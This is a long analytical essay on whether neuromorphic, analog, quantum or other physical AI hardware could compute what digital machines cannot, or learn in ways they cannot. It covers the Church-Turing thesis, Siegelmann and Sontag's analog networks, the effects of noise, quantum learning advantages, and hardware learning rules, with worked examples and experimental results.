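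A recent claim shows how much may depend on algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on October 26, 2026 that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which a computer looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model is said to have found a subexponential method. The time such a method needs grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but may still grow faster than n³ or any other fixed power. The middle row of the table illustrates such growth but is not OpenAI's formula. Independent specialists had not yet verified the proofs when NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* appeared.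 If the proofs hold up, a new algorithm will have achieved something that no fixed increase in speed could.

Speed alone might still amount to a difference in kind. The seven-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier needs about 14 billion operations to produce one token. A clerk could in principle do the same computation by hand, but at one operation a second, without sleeping, it would take about 440 years.

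Advocates of new hardware could make the same argument about learning. Suppose that a brain-like device learned as a person does, and that a digital simulation of it ran a million times slower than real time. Twenty years of growing up and education would take the simulation 20 million years, so it would not be useful to say that digital computers could do the same thing "just more slowly".

This seems to me the best case for hardware, but it assumes that a digital machine can get the same abilities only by imitating the device in detail, and that the gap lasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate a millionfold gap would close in six years. But much of the growth comes from buying more chips, which does little to speed up a process whose steps have to happen one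 after another.

A machine can also excel at a problem that it can't feasibly solve in full. In theory, a player could play Go perfectly by searching every line to the end, but Hutter thinks that a computer made from all the matter in the universe would probably still be too small to do it. AlphaGo beat the best human players anyway, by using neural networks to guide its search. Genewein and colleagues say that adding compute to brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, and that the gains come from making the search more efficient. Many limits in complexity theory also concern the worst cases, and good approximate answers may take far less computation.

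#### Concepts

A concept that people haven't learned is different from one they can't learn. In a 1998 post, Bostrom illustrates this with a gifted child from ancient Rome, who would do as well as anyone if she grew up today. He thought no amount of education would let us keep up in an age of superintelligences. Deutsch would disagree, and nobody has yet found a concept that could settle the matter.

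The difference between humans and chimpanzees is the best evidence that one mind can have concepts that another cannot grasp. But it is awkward evidence for the hardware argument, because human brains work on the same physical principles as chimpanzee brains. The human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that it is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Enlarging and rewiring an existing kind of brain was enough to produce a difference in kind by this standard.

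Brain size can't be the whole explanation, since a sperm whale's brain is five times larger than ours. Some of the human advantage also comes from language and from what earlier generations wrote down. An advocate of brain-like chips can also reply that evolution was enlarging the right sort of hardware. But the ape-human case gives no reason to think a new paradigm is necessary. It fits at least as well with the view that more of the same hardware, arranged differently, can produce new abilities, as some researchers claim for larger AI models.

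Whether people can learn a concept also depends on who they are and how long they have. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch recalled that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, without any idea what it was for. He could not then have followed how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors, but years later he could. An experiment that gave people an afternoon to learn a machine's new concept would therefore prove very little if they failed. Success would be more informative, because it would show that people could learn the concept.

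#### Checking

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can test whether a proposed set of true and false values satisfies a 3-SAT formula by going through the conditions one at a time, even if finding those values would take a computer centuries. A machine can therefore far exceed people at solving problems while people remain able to check its work. But if the machine's answer is that no solution exists, there may be no short way to confirm it.

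The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a proof-checking language, a day after the model found it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of it, are helping to organize an independent review. Impagliazzo told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he would have preferred a discovery by "a human who could explain their thought process". He expects people to be left with verifying and explaining, and perhaps not for long. For now, though, people can check this result even though they didn't find it.

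Hutter describes a possible uncheckable case, in which outsiders watch a society of very fast digital minds. At first they could record it and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually its activity might look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Using checkability as a test runs into the same problem, because people who can't check a result at all can't tell a profound discovery from a mistake. A machine that produced elaborate nonsense could therefore appear to pass. Another machine might do the checking, but then people would have to trust that one.

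If a digital computer can simulate a new device, it can reproduce every concept the device forms and every explanation it gives, including those that people can't learn or check. Those human limits therefore don't distinguish the device from a digital computer. New hardware could differ in kind from today's chips only by computing functions that those chips can't, or by doing in a practical amount of time what digital machines never could.

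## Whether other physics can compute what digital machines cannot

The strictest test for a difference in kind is whether a machine computes something that no digital machine can. The best-known function that digital machines cannot compute is the halting function, which maps the text of any program to whether that program eventually stops or runs forever.

A short proof shows that no program computes it. Suppose a program H always gave the correct output. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no program like H can exist.

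### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church separately proposed exact definitions of calculation. Turing's was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that such a machine can do any calculation a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that modern digital computers can do any calculation such a machine can, until they run out of time or memory.

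The thesis has no generally accepted proof, because "by rote" is not a mathematical term, but the evidence for it is strong. Turing argued that a human clerk can recognize only finitely many symbols, see a limited part of the page at once and be in finitely many relevant states of mind, and he showed that his machine could reproduce the work of any such clerk. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's but covers exactly the same functions, as does every serious alternative proposed since.

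The Church-Turing thesis, however, is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns that many writers confuse it with a claim about what machines can compute. To conclude that a digital computer can simulate any new chip, we need the stronger physical claim that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. David Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of this claim in 1985. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics and is still an open question.

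None of the possible exceptions resembles a chip that anyone proposes to build for AI. One is an imaginary computer that does its first step in one second, its second in half a second, its third in a quarter, and so on. It could therefore finish infinitely many steps in two seconds and work out whether any given program halts. Some physicists and logicians have designed a relativistic version that would exploit the way gravity slows time, and they argue that it breaks no accepted physical principle. Another result is that, for certain idealized quantum materials, deciding whether there is a gap above the lowest energy level is at least as hard as the halting problem, though Toby Cubitt, who helped prove this, concedes that the models in the proof are somewhat artificial.

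Some new chips almost certainly cannot compute anything that existing digital machines cannot. The logician Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any machine that works in discrete steps, provided that there is a lower limit on the size of its parts, an upper limit on the speed of its signals, and a few similar conditions are met. A digital neuromorphic chip like Loihi 2 fits this description well enough, but Gandy noted that analog machines do not.

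The extended Church-Turing thesis adds a claim about speed. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's version, if some device computes a function in time T(n) for an input of size n, then a Turing machine can compute it in time

T(n)ᵏ

for some fixed power k. If this holds, new physics can never turn a problem that grows exponentially into one that grows like n² or n³. Yao drew the consequence that engineers who want more efficient computers need only improve the technology of the present designs.

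A simulation that the extended thesis counts as efficient can still be too slow for practical use. Suppose a device needs n² steps and the simulation needs the square of that, n⁴. For an input of size 1,000, the device takes a million steps and the simulation takes a trillion, which makes it a million times slower. So even if both the physical thesis and the extended thesis are true, they leave open how large the slowdown is, which is what matters most to a practical engineer.

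### Testing a new chip by simulating it

If a digital machine can simulate a new chip, researchers can test many of the chip's expected benefits before anyone builds it. For example, if a brain-like learning rule gives a difference in kind, a small network using the rule, simulated on GPUs, should already show some of the gain. It might learn from fewer examples than a backpropagation network of the same size, or keep old skills better while it learns new ones. The simulation would run slowly and use a lot of electricity, but that wouldn't affect what the network learned.

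A noisy analog chip never behaves exactly the same way twice, so a digital simulation only has to resemble the chip as closely as one run of the chip resembles another, which does not require modeling every atom. If the noise helps the chip learn, the simulation can add random numbers of the same size and spread.

The test takes little computing time for small networks, but the time rises quickly as networks grow. The table assumes ten arithmetic operations each time a connection passes a signal, and a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Both are round numbers, and moving data would make the real times longer.

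| Simulated network | Signals per connection per second | Time for one GPU to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| A billion connections | 10 | 1 millisecond |
| A billion connections | 10 million | 17 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ connections, the upper end of estimates for a human brain | 10 | 17 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ connections | 10 million | 32 years |

Even the device in the last row may be feasible to simulate, because it runs a million times faster than a brain and would need only about ten minutes for as much activity as a brain fits into twenty years. On these assumptions, simulating those ten minutes takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the largest training runs of 2025 used. A hundred thousand GPUs could do it in ten weeks if they shared the work perfectly.

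Simulation fails as a test here because researchers could not run it at a large enough scale. Spiking networks send small, irregular messages between distant parts, which GPUs handle badly, and a connection might need a thousand operations per signal instead of ten. Researchers would also have to try many designs, since the first would rarely work. If the advantage appeared only in a brain-sized network after years of experience, finding it by simulation would take too much computation, and the failure of small simulations would prove little. Neural networks trained by backpropagation were also unimpressive on many tasks until people could make them large.

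However, advocates who claim this exception should be able to explain why they expect it. It would be peculiar for an advantage to be absent at a million, a billion and a hundred billion connections and then appear at a larger size. A gain that grew steadily with size in simulation would be good evidence for such an advantage, while finding no gain at any size that is feasible to simulate would be weaker evidence against it. The SOEN chip that Shainline described is far too small to qualify for the exception.

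The test also assumes that somebody knows the device's equations. The physical thesis is only that a suitable program exists, and a material that its makers do not understand might do something useful before anyone could model it. Herbert Jaeger, who works on the theory of unconventional computing, raises a related objection in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020). He objects to the standard picture of a computer that takes an input, processes it without further input and returns an output, because a brain responds to a continuous stream of signals while it works. He wants a wider theory that includes such systems, but he accepts that digital computers can perform any information-processing task that someone can specify formally. Digital computers handle streams by finishing each piece of work before the next one arrives, so when they can't keep up, the problem is again speed.

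### Analog networks with exact weights

The best-known argument that analog machines can compute more than digital ones comes from a theorem. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back to the units that sent them. Each unit holds a value x between 0 and 1, and at every step it computes

new x = σ(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b₁u₁ + … + bₘuₘ + c)

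where the u's are outside inputs, the a's, b's and c are fixed weights, and σ cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. If all the weights are fractions, such as 3/7, the network is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine. If even one weight may be any real number, with an endless string of digits that follows no rule, the network can do more.

It does so by storing the answers in that weight. For example, the weight could be a number between 0 and 1 whose first decimal digit is 1 if the first possible program halts and 0 if it doesn't, whose second digit does the same for the second program, and so on. Multiplying by ten and removing the whole-number part shifts the next digit to the front. The machine can look up whether the millionth program halts by shifting a million times.

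Siegelmann and Sontag's construction is more economical. For each input length, the weight encodes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that gives the right answer for every input of that length. They write the circuit descriptions one after the other in base 9, using only even digits, which leaves gaps between the permitted values so that the network never has to distinguish two almost equal numbers. A fixed network of about a thousand units reads out the circuit for the length of its input and runs it. Given time that grows exponentially with the length of the input, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including the halting problem.

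If this imaginary machine's running time may grow only as a fixed power of the input's length, it can solve some problems that no Turing machine can, but not most of them. Siegelmann and Sontag also think this time limit would probably prevent it from solving the hard search problems called NP-hard, such as finding the shortest round trip through many cities.

#### What "exact" demands

They worked out that for the network to give the right answer after T steps, its weights must be accurate to a number of binary digits proportional to T. Each further digit halves the error that the hardware may make. Reading the hundredth digit of a base-9 weight requires holding that weight to about one part in 10⁹⁵. Physicists have measured the magnetic moment of the electron, one of the most precisely known quantities in science, to about 13 digits.

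One reply is that a physical quantity can have an exact value without anybody measuring it. Siegelmann and Sontag compare their weights to the stiffness of a spring, which affects how the spring moves whether or not we know it. But they add that one could replace the true stiffness with a fraction and get the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time. Since machines run for finite times, a digital computer that stores enough digits can reproduce whatever the analog network does in its lifetime.

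The logician Martin Davis, who first formulated the halting problem, thought the result was less surprising than it sounded. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, a 2002 message to a mailing list, he pointed out that the weights are in effect inputs. A network that may have arbitrary inputs can produce arbitrary outputs, which he called "not an astounding feat". To make a network that solves the halting problem, somebody must first put the solution into the weight, and no procedure exists for finding it. Siegelmann's later work supports this reading to some extent. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation* describes how she and two colleagues ranked networks by the amount of information in their weights and found that computing power rose with that amount.

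#### What noise does

Real circuits are also noisy, which defeats the scheme. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of analog noise reduces such machines to finite automata, which have a fixed, finite number of states. Roughly speaking, noise blurs neighbouring values together, so the machine can reliably distinguish only a limited number of values between 0 and 1, and all the digits beyond that limit are lost.

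A finite automaton is weaker than a Turing machine. It can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it may have to remember more open brackets than it has states. Any real computer with a fixed memory is also a finite automaton, so this limit does not make noisy analog chips worse than digital ones. Maass and Orponen also note that their model includes digital computation with noise. The theorem removes the claimed advantage of analog chips because it applies the same limit to both kinds.

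Siegelmann avoids the need for exact weights by using a random coin. Her network's weights are all fractions, but it can toss a coin whose exact chance of heads is a number with uncomputable digits, and it estimates those digits by counting heads. In theory, this lets the network compute things a Turing machine cannot. But it is extremely slow, because the error in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. Twenty binary digits take about a trillion tosses, and each further digit multiplies that number by four. The network also still needs a coin whose bias encodes useful information.

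#### Whether an experiment could settle it

Some researchers have tried to build such a machine. Younger (2017) described tests meant to verify the super-Turing capability of a physical analog network called OpticARNN. It is hard to see how any test could verify this. Davis argued, in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. A program containing a list of the recorded outputs would print the same ones, however many there were. The evidence would have to come from a well-confirmed physical theory, and present theories give no reason to expect that a machine could use exact real numbers.

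Popular accounts claim more than the research does. In *The Expectations And Possibility Of Adaptive AI Hardware*, an article written with the chip developer Lars Wood, de Joya claims that analog semiconductors have now made super-Turing AI possible, but gives no measurements. The main evidence is an experiment at Keio University in Japan, in which a single-celled amoeba found good round trips between cities in a time that grew only in proportion to the number of cities. De Joya takes this as confirming Siegelmann and Sontag. But a digital computer can find the shortest trip, so the task involves no uncomputable function. The amoeba found only near-best trips, which digital programs also find quickly. The published experiments used at most eight cities, which allow just 2,520 different round trips.

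Siegelmann and Sontag, more careful than some of their admirers, wrote that their work, which assumes infinite precision, was perhaps "not at all relevant" to understanding the brain, because neurons seem to be imprecise devices.

### What the proof about neuromorphic computing shows

In *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete*, Date, Schuman and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about a model of chips that send spikes. Each neuron in the model has a threshold and a leak, and each connection has a weight and a delay. A neuron adds up the signals that arrive, fires once the total passes its threshold, and then returns to zero. The leak determines how quickly a total below the threshold decays.

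They built circuits for a few basic operations that can be combined to produce every computable function. The circuit for adding one to a number x has two input neurons, one receiving x and the other receiving 1. Both connect with weight 1 to a third neuron, which fires with the value x + 1. The circuits for repeating an operation, or for searching until a condition holds, are much larger but work on the same principle. Combining these circuits lets the model compute everything a Turing machine can.

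The proof shows that such networks can compute at least as much as a Turing machine. Date and colleagues observe that ordinary computers can simulate these networks exactly, so the model cannot compute more than a Turing machine either. Neuromorphic computing in this form is therefore exactly as general as the computing we already have, although readers who see "Turing-complete" in a headline may take it for a claim of new power.

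The theorem also does not fully cover real chips. The model assumes infinitely many neurons, any of which can connect to any other, and its spikes carry whole numbers, whereas the spikes on most hardware are all alike. Its weights are fixed, so it does not include learning. The proof addresses only what the circuits can eventually compute, so it gives no reason to think that they would do it quickly or with little energy.

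### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the only kind of machine that probably violates the extended thesis, though they don't violate the original one. Each quantum bit, or qubit, can combine 0 and 1, so describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Measuring the qubits yields only one string of 0s and 1s, with a probability that depends on its amplitude. A quantum algorithm must therefore make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, which researchers know how to do only for problems with a suitable structure.

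The most famous is finding the prime factors of a large number, and much of today's encryption depends on this being hard. The steps required by Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm grow roughly as the cube of the number's length, while the time required by the best known digital methods grows faster than any fixed power of that length. Another is predicting how molecules and materials behave, since they are quantum systems themselves. The gain is much smaller for plain trial and error, where Lov Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps. In the earlier example of a committee choosing among projects, it would let a computer handle 92 projects in a day instead of 46 if quantum steps were as fast as digital ones, but they are slower.

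Quantum computers can't compute any function that a digital machine can't. A digital machine can keep track of all the amplitudes and work out the probability of every result. Storing the amplitudes for 50 qubits would take about 18 petabytes of memory, and for 300 qubits there would be more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. A machine can instead compute them a little at a time, which takes modest memory but an impractical amount of time. For certain problems, quantum computers do appear to make feasible what is infeasible on digital machines. However, nobody has proved that a fast digital method of factoring doesn't exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the debate about the extended thesis continues.

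#### Whether AI has problems of this kind

Machine learning once looked like an excellent use for quantum computers, because it consists largely of operations on huge tables of numbers, and a few dozen qubits have enough amplitudes to represent such a table. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. It seemed exponentially faster than any digital algorithm.

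Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to prove that no digital algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm, but in 2018 she found one that nearly did. The quantum algorithm needs data stored in a special form that can be loaded into qubits quickly. Tang noticed that this form also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. Because people's tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns, a modest sample is enough to reconstruct them. Her result eliminated the quantum algorithm's exponential advantage, leaving at most a polynomial one. She and others then used the same idea to challenge quantum algorithms for several other tasks, including finding the main directions of variation in a dataset.

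These results don't cover every quantum learning algorithm. They depend on data with few underlying patterns, and Tang's first method was too slow to be practical. But they show how a comparison between quantum and classical algorithms can mislead when only one of them gets its data in a convenient form.

Quantum hardware has a firmer advantage when the data are themselves quantum. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that a learner with a quantum memory can predict some properties of an unknown quantum system from exponentially fewer experiments than a learner who measures one copy at a time. Under the uncertainty principle, certain pairs of properties can't be measured together on a single copy. A learner who measures two copies jointly can measure related quantities at the same time, and these reveal how strong each property is. The team demonstrated the effect with up to 40 qubits.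 The proof counts experiments rather than computational steps, so unlike the case for a quantum advantage in factoring, it doesn't assume that some calculation is hard for digital computers.

Experiments went further in 2025, when a team using entangled light learned the noise in a complicated optical process from nearly a trillion times fewer samples than any method without entanglement would need. The same year, Huang and colleagues at Google trained a generative model on a 68-qubit processor, and it learned to produce patterns of 0s and 1s that digital computers cannot feasibly generate. They chose these patterns for their difficulty on digital machines rather than for any practical use.

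So quantum hardware can make a learner better in a way that more GPUs could not, if the learner is studying a quantum system and can hold it in quantum memory. That could matter a great deal for chemistry and sensors. None of these results establishes a comparable gain for classical data such as text, pictures and mathematical proofs.

In an interview, TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), Deutsch said that some quantum algorithms are far more efficient than any classical one, but that he expected them to serve special purposes, such as developing drugs, and not to play a central part in AI or artificial general intelligence. He expected this mainly because he thinks general intelligence requires the ability to create new explanations, and that what is missing is an understanding of how to program this ability. Even if his account of creativity is wrong, nobody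 has named a step in human-like reasoning for which a quantum speed-up is known.

### Penrose's claim

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain does something no computer can, quantum computers included. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argues that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her understanding can't consist in following those rules. He looks for its source in a still unknown theory that joins quantum physics and gravity. The standard reply is that she can show only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, which a machine following the rules can also prove. To do better, she would have to know that the rules governing her own reasoning never lead to a contradiction, and people can't be sure of that,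 since they often contradict themselves. Siegelmann and Sontag suggested that their networks might offer another answer to Penrose, since they exceed Turing machines without any new physics, but that answer needs the exact weights that noise destroys. If Penrose were right, a chip would still have to use undiscovered physics, and none of the six hardware families is designed to do that.

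## How learning in hardware works and how far it has got

If no proposed AI chip can compute a function that digital machines can't, any difference in kind would have to come from how the chip learns. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues reviewed the attempts so far at learning in hardware in *Training of physical neural networks* (Nature, 2025). They think machines that use analog physics could one day allow AI models many orders of magnitude larger than today's, but such machines now exist only as small laboratory demonstrations.

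### A crossbar of adjustable resistors

The easiest learning device to understand is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance, G, which measures how easily current flows through it. Many crossbars use memristors, whose conductance changes when they receive a voltage pulse and then stays at the new value.

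To use the crossbar, a circuit applies an input voltage V_i to each row. By Ohm's law, the resistor where row i meets column j passes a current of G_ij × V_i. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents entering a column add up, so the total current from column j is

I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

A crossbar computes all the weighted sums in a neural network layer at once, without fetching the weights from a separate memory.

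Take a crossbar with two rows and two columns, and put 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2. If the conductances in column 1 are 50 and 30 microsiemens, its current is 50 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 13 microamperes. With 20 and 60 microsiemens, column 2 gives 20 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 = 10 microamperes. Now suppose that the correct outputs were 10 and 13. The usual training step, which lowers the squared error, is

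change in G_ij = η × (target_j − I_j) × V_i

With η set to 10, the update looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance in row 1 (0.2 V) | 50 → 44 | 20 → 26 |
| Conductance in row 2 (0.1 V) | 30 → 27 | 60 → 63 |
| Target current | 10 | 13 |
| Actual current | 13 → 11.5 | 10 → 11.5 |

One round of pulses halves the error in both columns. The resistors on row 1 change twice as much as those on row 2 because they received twice the voltage and so contributed more to the error.

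The crossbar multiplies and adds, but it doesn't subtract each current from its target or work out the four changes. For one layer, engineers could build circuits for these steps into the chip, because each change depends only on the voltage of the resistor's row and the error in its column. In most experiments, an ordinary computer does these steps instead and tells the chip where to send pulses, though papers often call this "on-chip learning".

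A weight can be negative but a conductance can't, so designers use two memristors for each weight and take the difference between their conductances, G⁺ − G⁻.

### Why backpropagation is awkward in a physical system

Suppose the outputs of the crossbar feed a second crossbar. The error now appears only at the end, and how much a resistor in the first layer contributed to it depends on the weights in the second. Backpropagation handles this by sending the errors backwards. The error signal for unit j in the first layer is

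δ_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_k W_jk δ_k

Here z_j is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of its response curve at that point, W_jk is the weight from it to unit k in the next layer, and δ_k is the error signal at unit k.

A GPU has all these numbers in memory, but a physical network must obtain them another way. The sum uses the second layer's weights in the reverse direction. A crossbar can do this in principle if a circuit applies voltages to the columns and reads currents from the rows, but then the rows and columns both need equipment for applying voltages and measuring currents. Calculating the slope f′ requires knowing precisely how each physical component responds. The chip also has to store the activity of every unit until the errors arrive. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own experiments with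 earlier memristor experiments, one of which ran the backward pass in hardware, on a toy task with six devices.

The crudest alternative is to change one weight slightly, see whether the error falls, and move on to the next. This requires no knowledge of the device, but a network with a million weights needs about a million trials for each training step.

Another method, feedback alignment, sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. Ehrenstein (2025) reported in Physics Magazine that a variant of it trained a circuit combining light and electronics, which learned quickly and tolerated noise well. Feedback alignment does much worse on harder tasks. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) ran software tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The same network reached 39%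 accuracy with direct feedback alignment and 86% with backpropagation.

### Rules that suit physical systems better

#### Physics-aware training

Physics-aware training keeps backpropagation but divides the work. The physical device produces the output y, and a computer compares y with the target. The computer then runs the backward pass through a digital model of the device:

new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂y × ∂f_model/∂θ

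where θ stands for the adjustable settings of the device, and f_model is the model's formula for the output. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, the preprint of the Nature review, explain that the model can be fairly inaccurate, as long as the step it suggests points roughly in the right direction. Errors in the model don't build up from layer to layer in the forward pass, because the device's real output replaces the model's prediction each time.

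*Training physical networks like neural networks* describes how the method made trainable networks out of light pulses in a crystal, an electronic oscillator and a vibrating metal plate. But the computer does all the learning, and the device is only adjusted.

#### Equilibrium propagation

Some physical systems settle into a state of lowest energy without anyone computing it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Equilibrium propagation compares two such states. First the system settles with only its inputs fixed, which is the free state. Then a weak force of strength β pulls the outputs towards the target, and the system settles again in a nudged state. Each parameter changes by

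change in θ = −(η/β) × (∂E/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂E/∂θ in the free state)

where E is the energy. This lowers the energy of states near the right answer compared with the energy of the state the system chose by itself, so next time it will settle closer to the target. If the nudge is small enough, the change points in the same direction as the one backpropagation would compute.

There is no backward pass because pulling on the outputs shifts the whole system slightly, and that shift carries the information about the error to every component.

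One circuit can't be in both states at once. Momeni and colleagues note that an experiment with memristor crossbars and one on a quantum machine from the company D-Wave both kept the first state in external memory. The D-Wave experiment matched software on MNIST, a standard test with handwritten digits, but the energy savings depend on doing without that memory.

#### Contrastive local learning

Contrastive local learning is a close relative designed for electrical networks. Instead of pulling on the outputs, the trainer fixes ("clamps") them at voltages slightly closer to the target. For ordinary resistors, the rule becomes very simple:

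change in G = γ × [(voltage drop in the free state)² − (voltage drop in the clamped state)²]

where γ sets the size of the step.

A circuit with two resistors is enough to show how it works. The resistors are connected in series between 1 volt and 0 volts, each has a conductance of 1, and the output is the voltage where they meet. The output starts at 0.5 volts, and the target is 0.6. The trainer clamps the output at 0.52 volts, which reduces the drop across the upper resistor from 0.5 to 0.48 volts and raises the drop across the lower one from 0.5 to 0.52. With γ = 10, the upper conductance rises to 1.196 and the lower one falls to 0.796. When the trainer releases the clamp, the output settles at 0.600 volts.

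Each resistor's circuit needed only that resistor's voltage drop in the free and clamped states, and did not receive the target or the other resistor's conductance. Builders can avoid external memory by making two copies of the network, one free and one clamped, which share their learned settings.

#### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. The network sees each example once with its correct label and once with a wrong label. Each layer has a "goodness", the sum of the squares of its units' activities h. Training raises the goodness for correct pairs and lowers it for wrong ones:

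change in w_ij = η × [(1 − p⁺) h_j⁺ x_i⁺ − p⁻ h_j⁻ x_i⁻]

Here x_i is the input to the weight, h_j is the activity of the unit the weight feeds, and plus and minus mark the correct and wrong pairs. The number p, between 0 and 1, rises with the layer's goodness and serves as the estimated probability that the label is correct. Once p is close to 1 for the correct pair and close to 0 for the wrong one, the layer's weights barely change.

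Every quantity in the formula is available in the layer itself. But earlier layers learn without any information about what later layers need. Hinton's original version does poorly in deep networks, though later versions have narrowed the gap.

### Results on real devices

The most complete example of learning in hardware is a very small network. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a circuit with 16 nodes and 32 transistor-based elements that uses contrastive local learning. Each element works out and makes its own adjustments, without a central processor or external memory. The experimenters only had to supply the examples and targets. Networks of this type have learned to fit simple curves and to compute XOR, where the output is on only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

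Renaudineau and colleagues, at Université Paris-Saclay and other French laboratories, used many more devices but left more of the work to a computer. They trained arrays of memristors to distinguish photographs of brown bears, sloth bears, polar bears and giant pandas. A standard image network, already trained in software, converted each photograph into 512 numbers, and the team passed 32 of these to the memristors.

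The team trained a single layer on one of their chips, which can multiply in its crossbar. The chip computed the outputs and changed its conductances, while a computer calculated which memristors should receive a pulse. A larger chip held a two-layer network but had no circuits for multiplication, so the team read out the conductances, did all the arithmetic in software and sent pulses back to the chip.

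Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, examined whether the 32-element design could be scaled up. In a detailed circuit simulator, they trained networks to classify radar signals, recognize handwritten digits and generate short sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens.

| Experiment | Adjustable weights | Result | What the device did | What a computer did |
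|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting transistor network | 32 | XOR and simple curves | Computed outputs, worked out changes and made them | Presented examples and targets |
| One-layer memristor network (Renaudineau and colleagues) | 128 | 69.5% on bears; 93.3% in software | Computed outputs and made changes | Processed photographs and worked out changes |
| Two-layer memristor network (Renaudineau and colleagues) | Up to 4,032 | 89.5–90.0% on bears; 93.8% in software | Stored weights and made changes | Everything else |
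| Simulated transistor networks (Pandey and colleagues) | 147 to 13,664 | 97.2% on radar signals, 98.1% on digits | Nothing | Everything |

Random guessing would get 25% of the bears right. In the two-layer network, forward-forward scored 89.5%, a variant that needs only one pass per photograph scored 89.6%, and backpropagation scored 90.0%. The differences between the three are within the noise, so giving up backpropagation caused no measurable loss of accuracy on this task. All three were somewhat less accurate than ordinary software.

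The pulses themselves used very little energy, about 35 picojoules each and 251 microjoules in total for a training run with the single-pass variant. With the team's newer memristors, a pulse would use 0.84 picojoules, compared with 387 picojoules for the conventional way of setting a memristor, which repeatedly writes and checks until the conductance is right. But reading the conductances with laboratory equipment used 21 millijoules, more than 80 times as much as the pulses. Neither figure includes the energy used by the instruments and the host computer, which ran for 6.5 hours. An old gaming GPU simulated the same training run in 11 seconds, using recordings of how real memristors respond. Slow laboratory instruments account for most of the 6.5 hours, so an integrated chip would do far better, but nobody has yet measured the energy use of a complete system.

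Pandey and colleagues' language network is less impressive than it sounds in the table, because all its transistors run directly from 112 inputs to 122 outputs, with no units in between. The digit network is built the same way. The main difficulty for learning rules is training the layers between input and output, which these two simulations don't test. The language network also received its tokens in a numerical form taken from SciBERT, a digital model that already encodes a good deal about how scientific words relate.

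### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an experiment that people still cite as evidence that hardware can do things its designers never thought of. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a digital chip whose small logic cells a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

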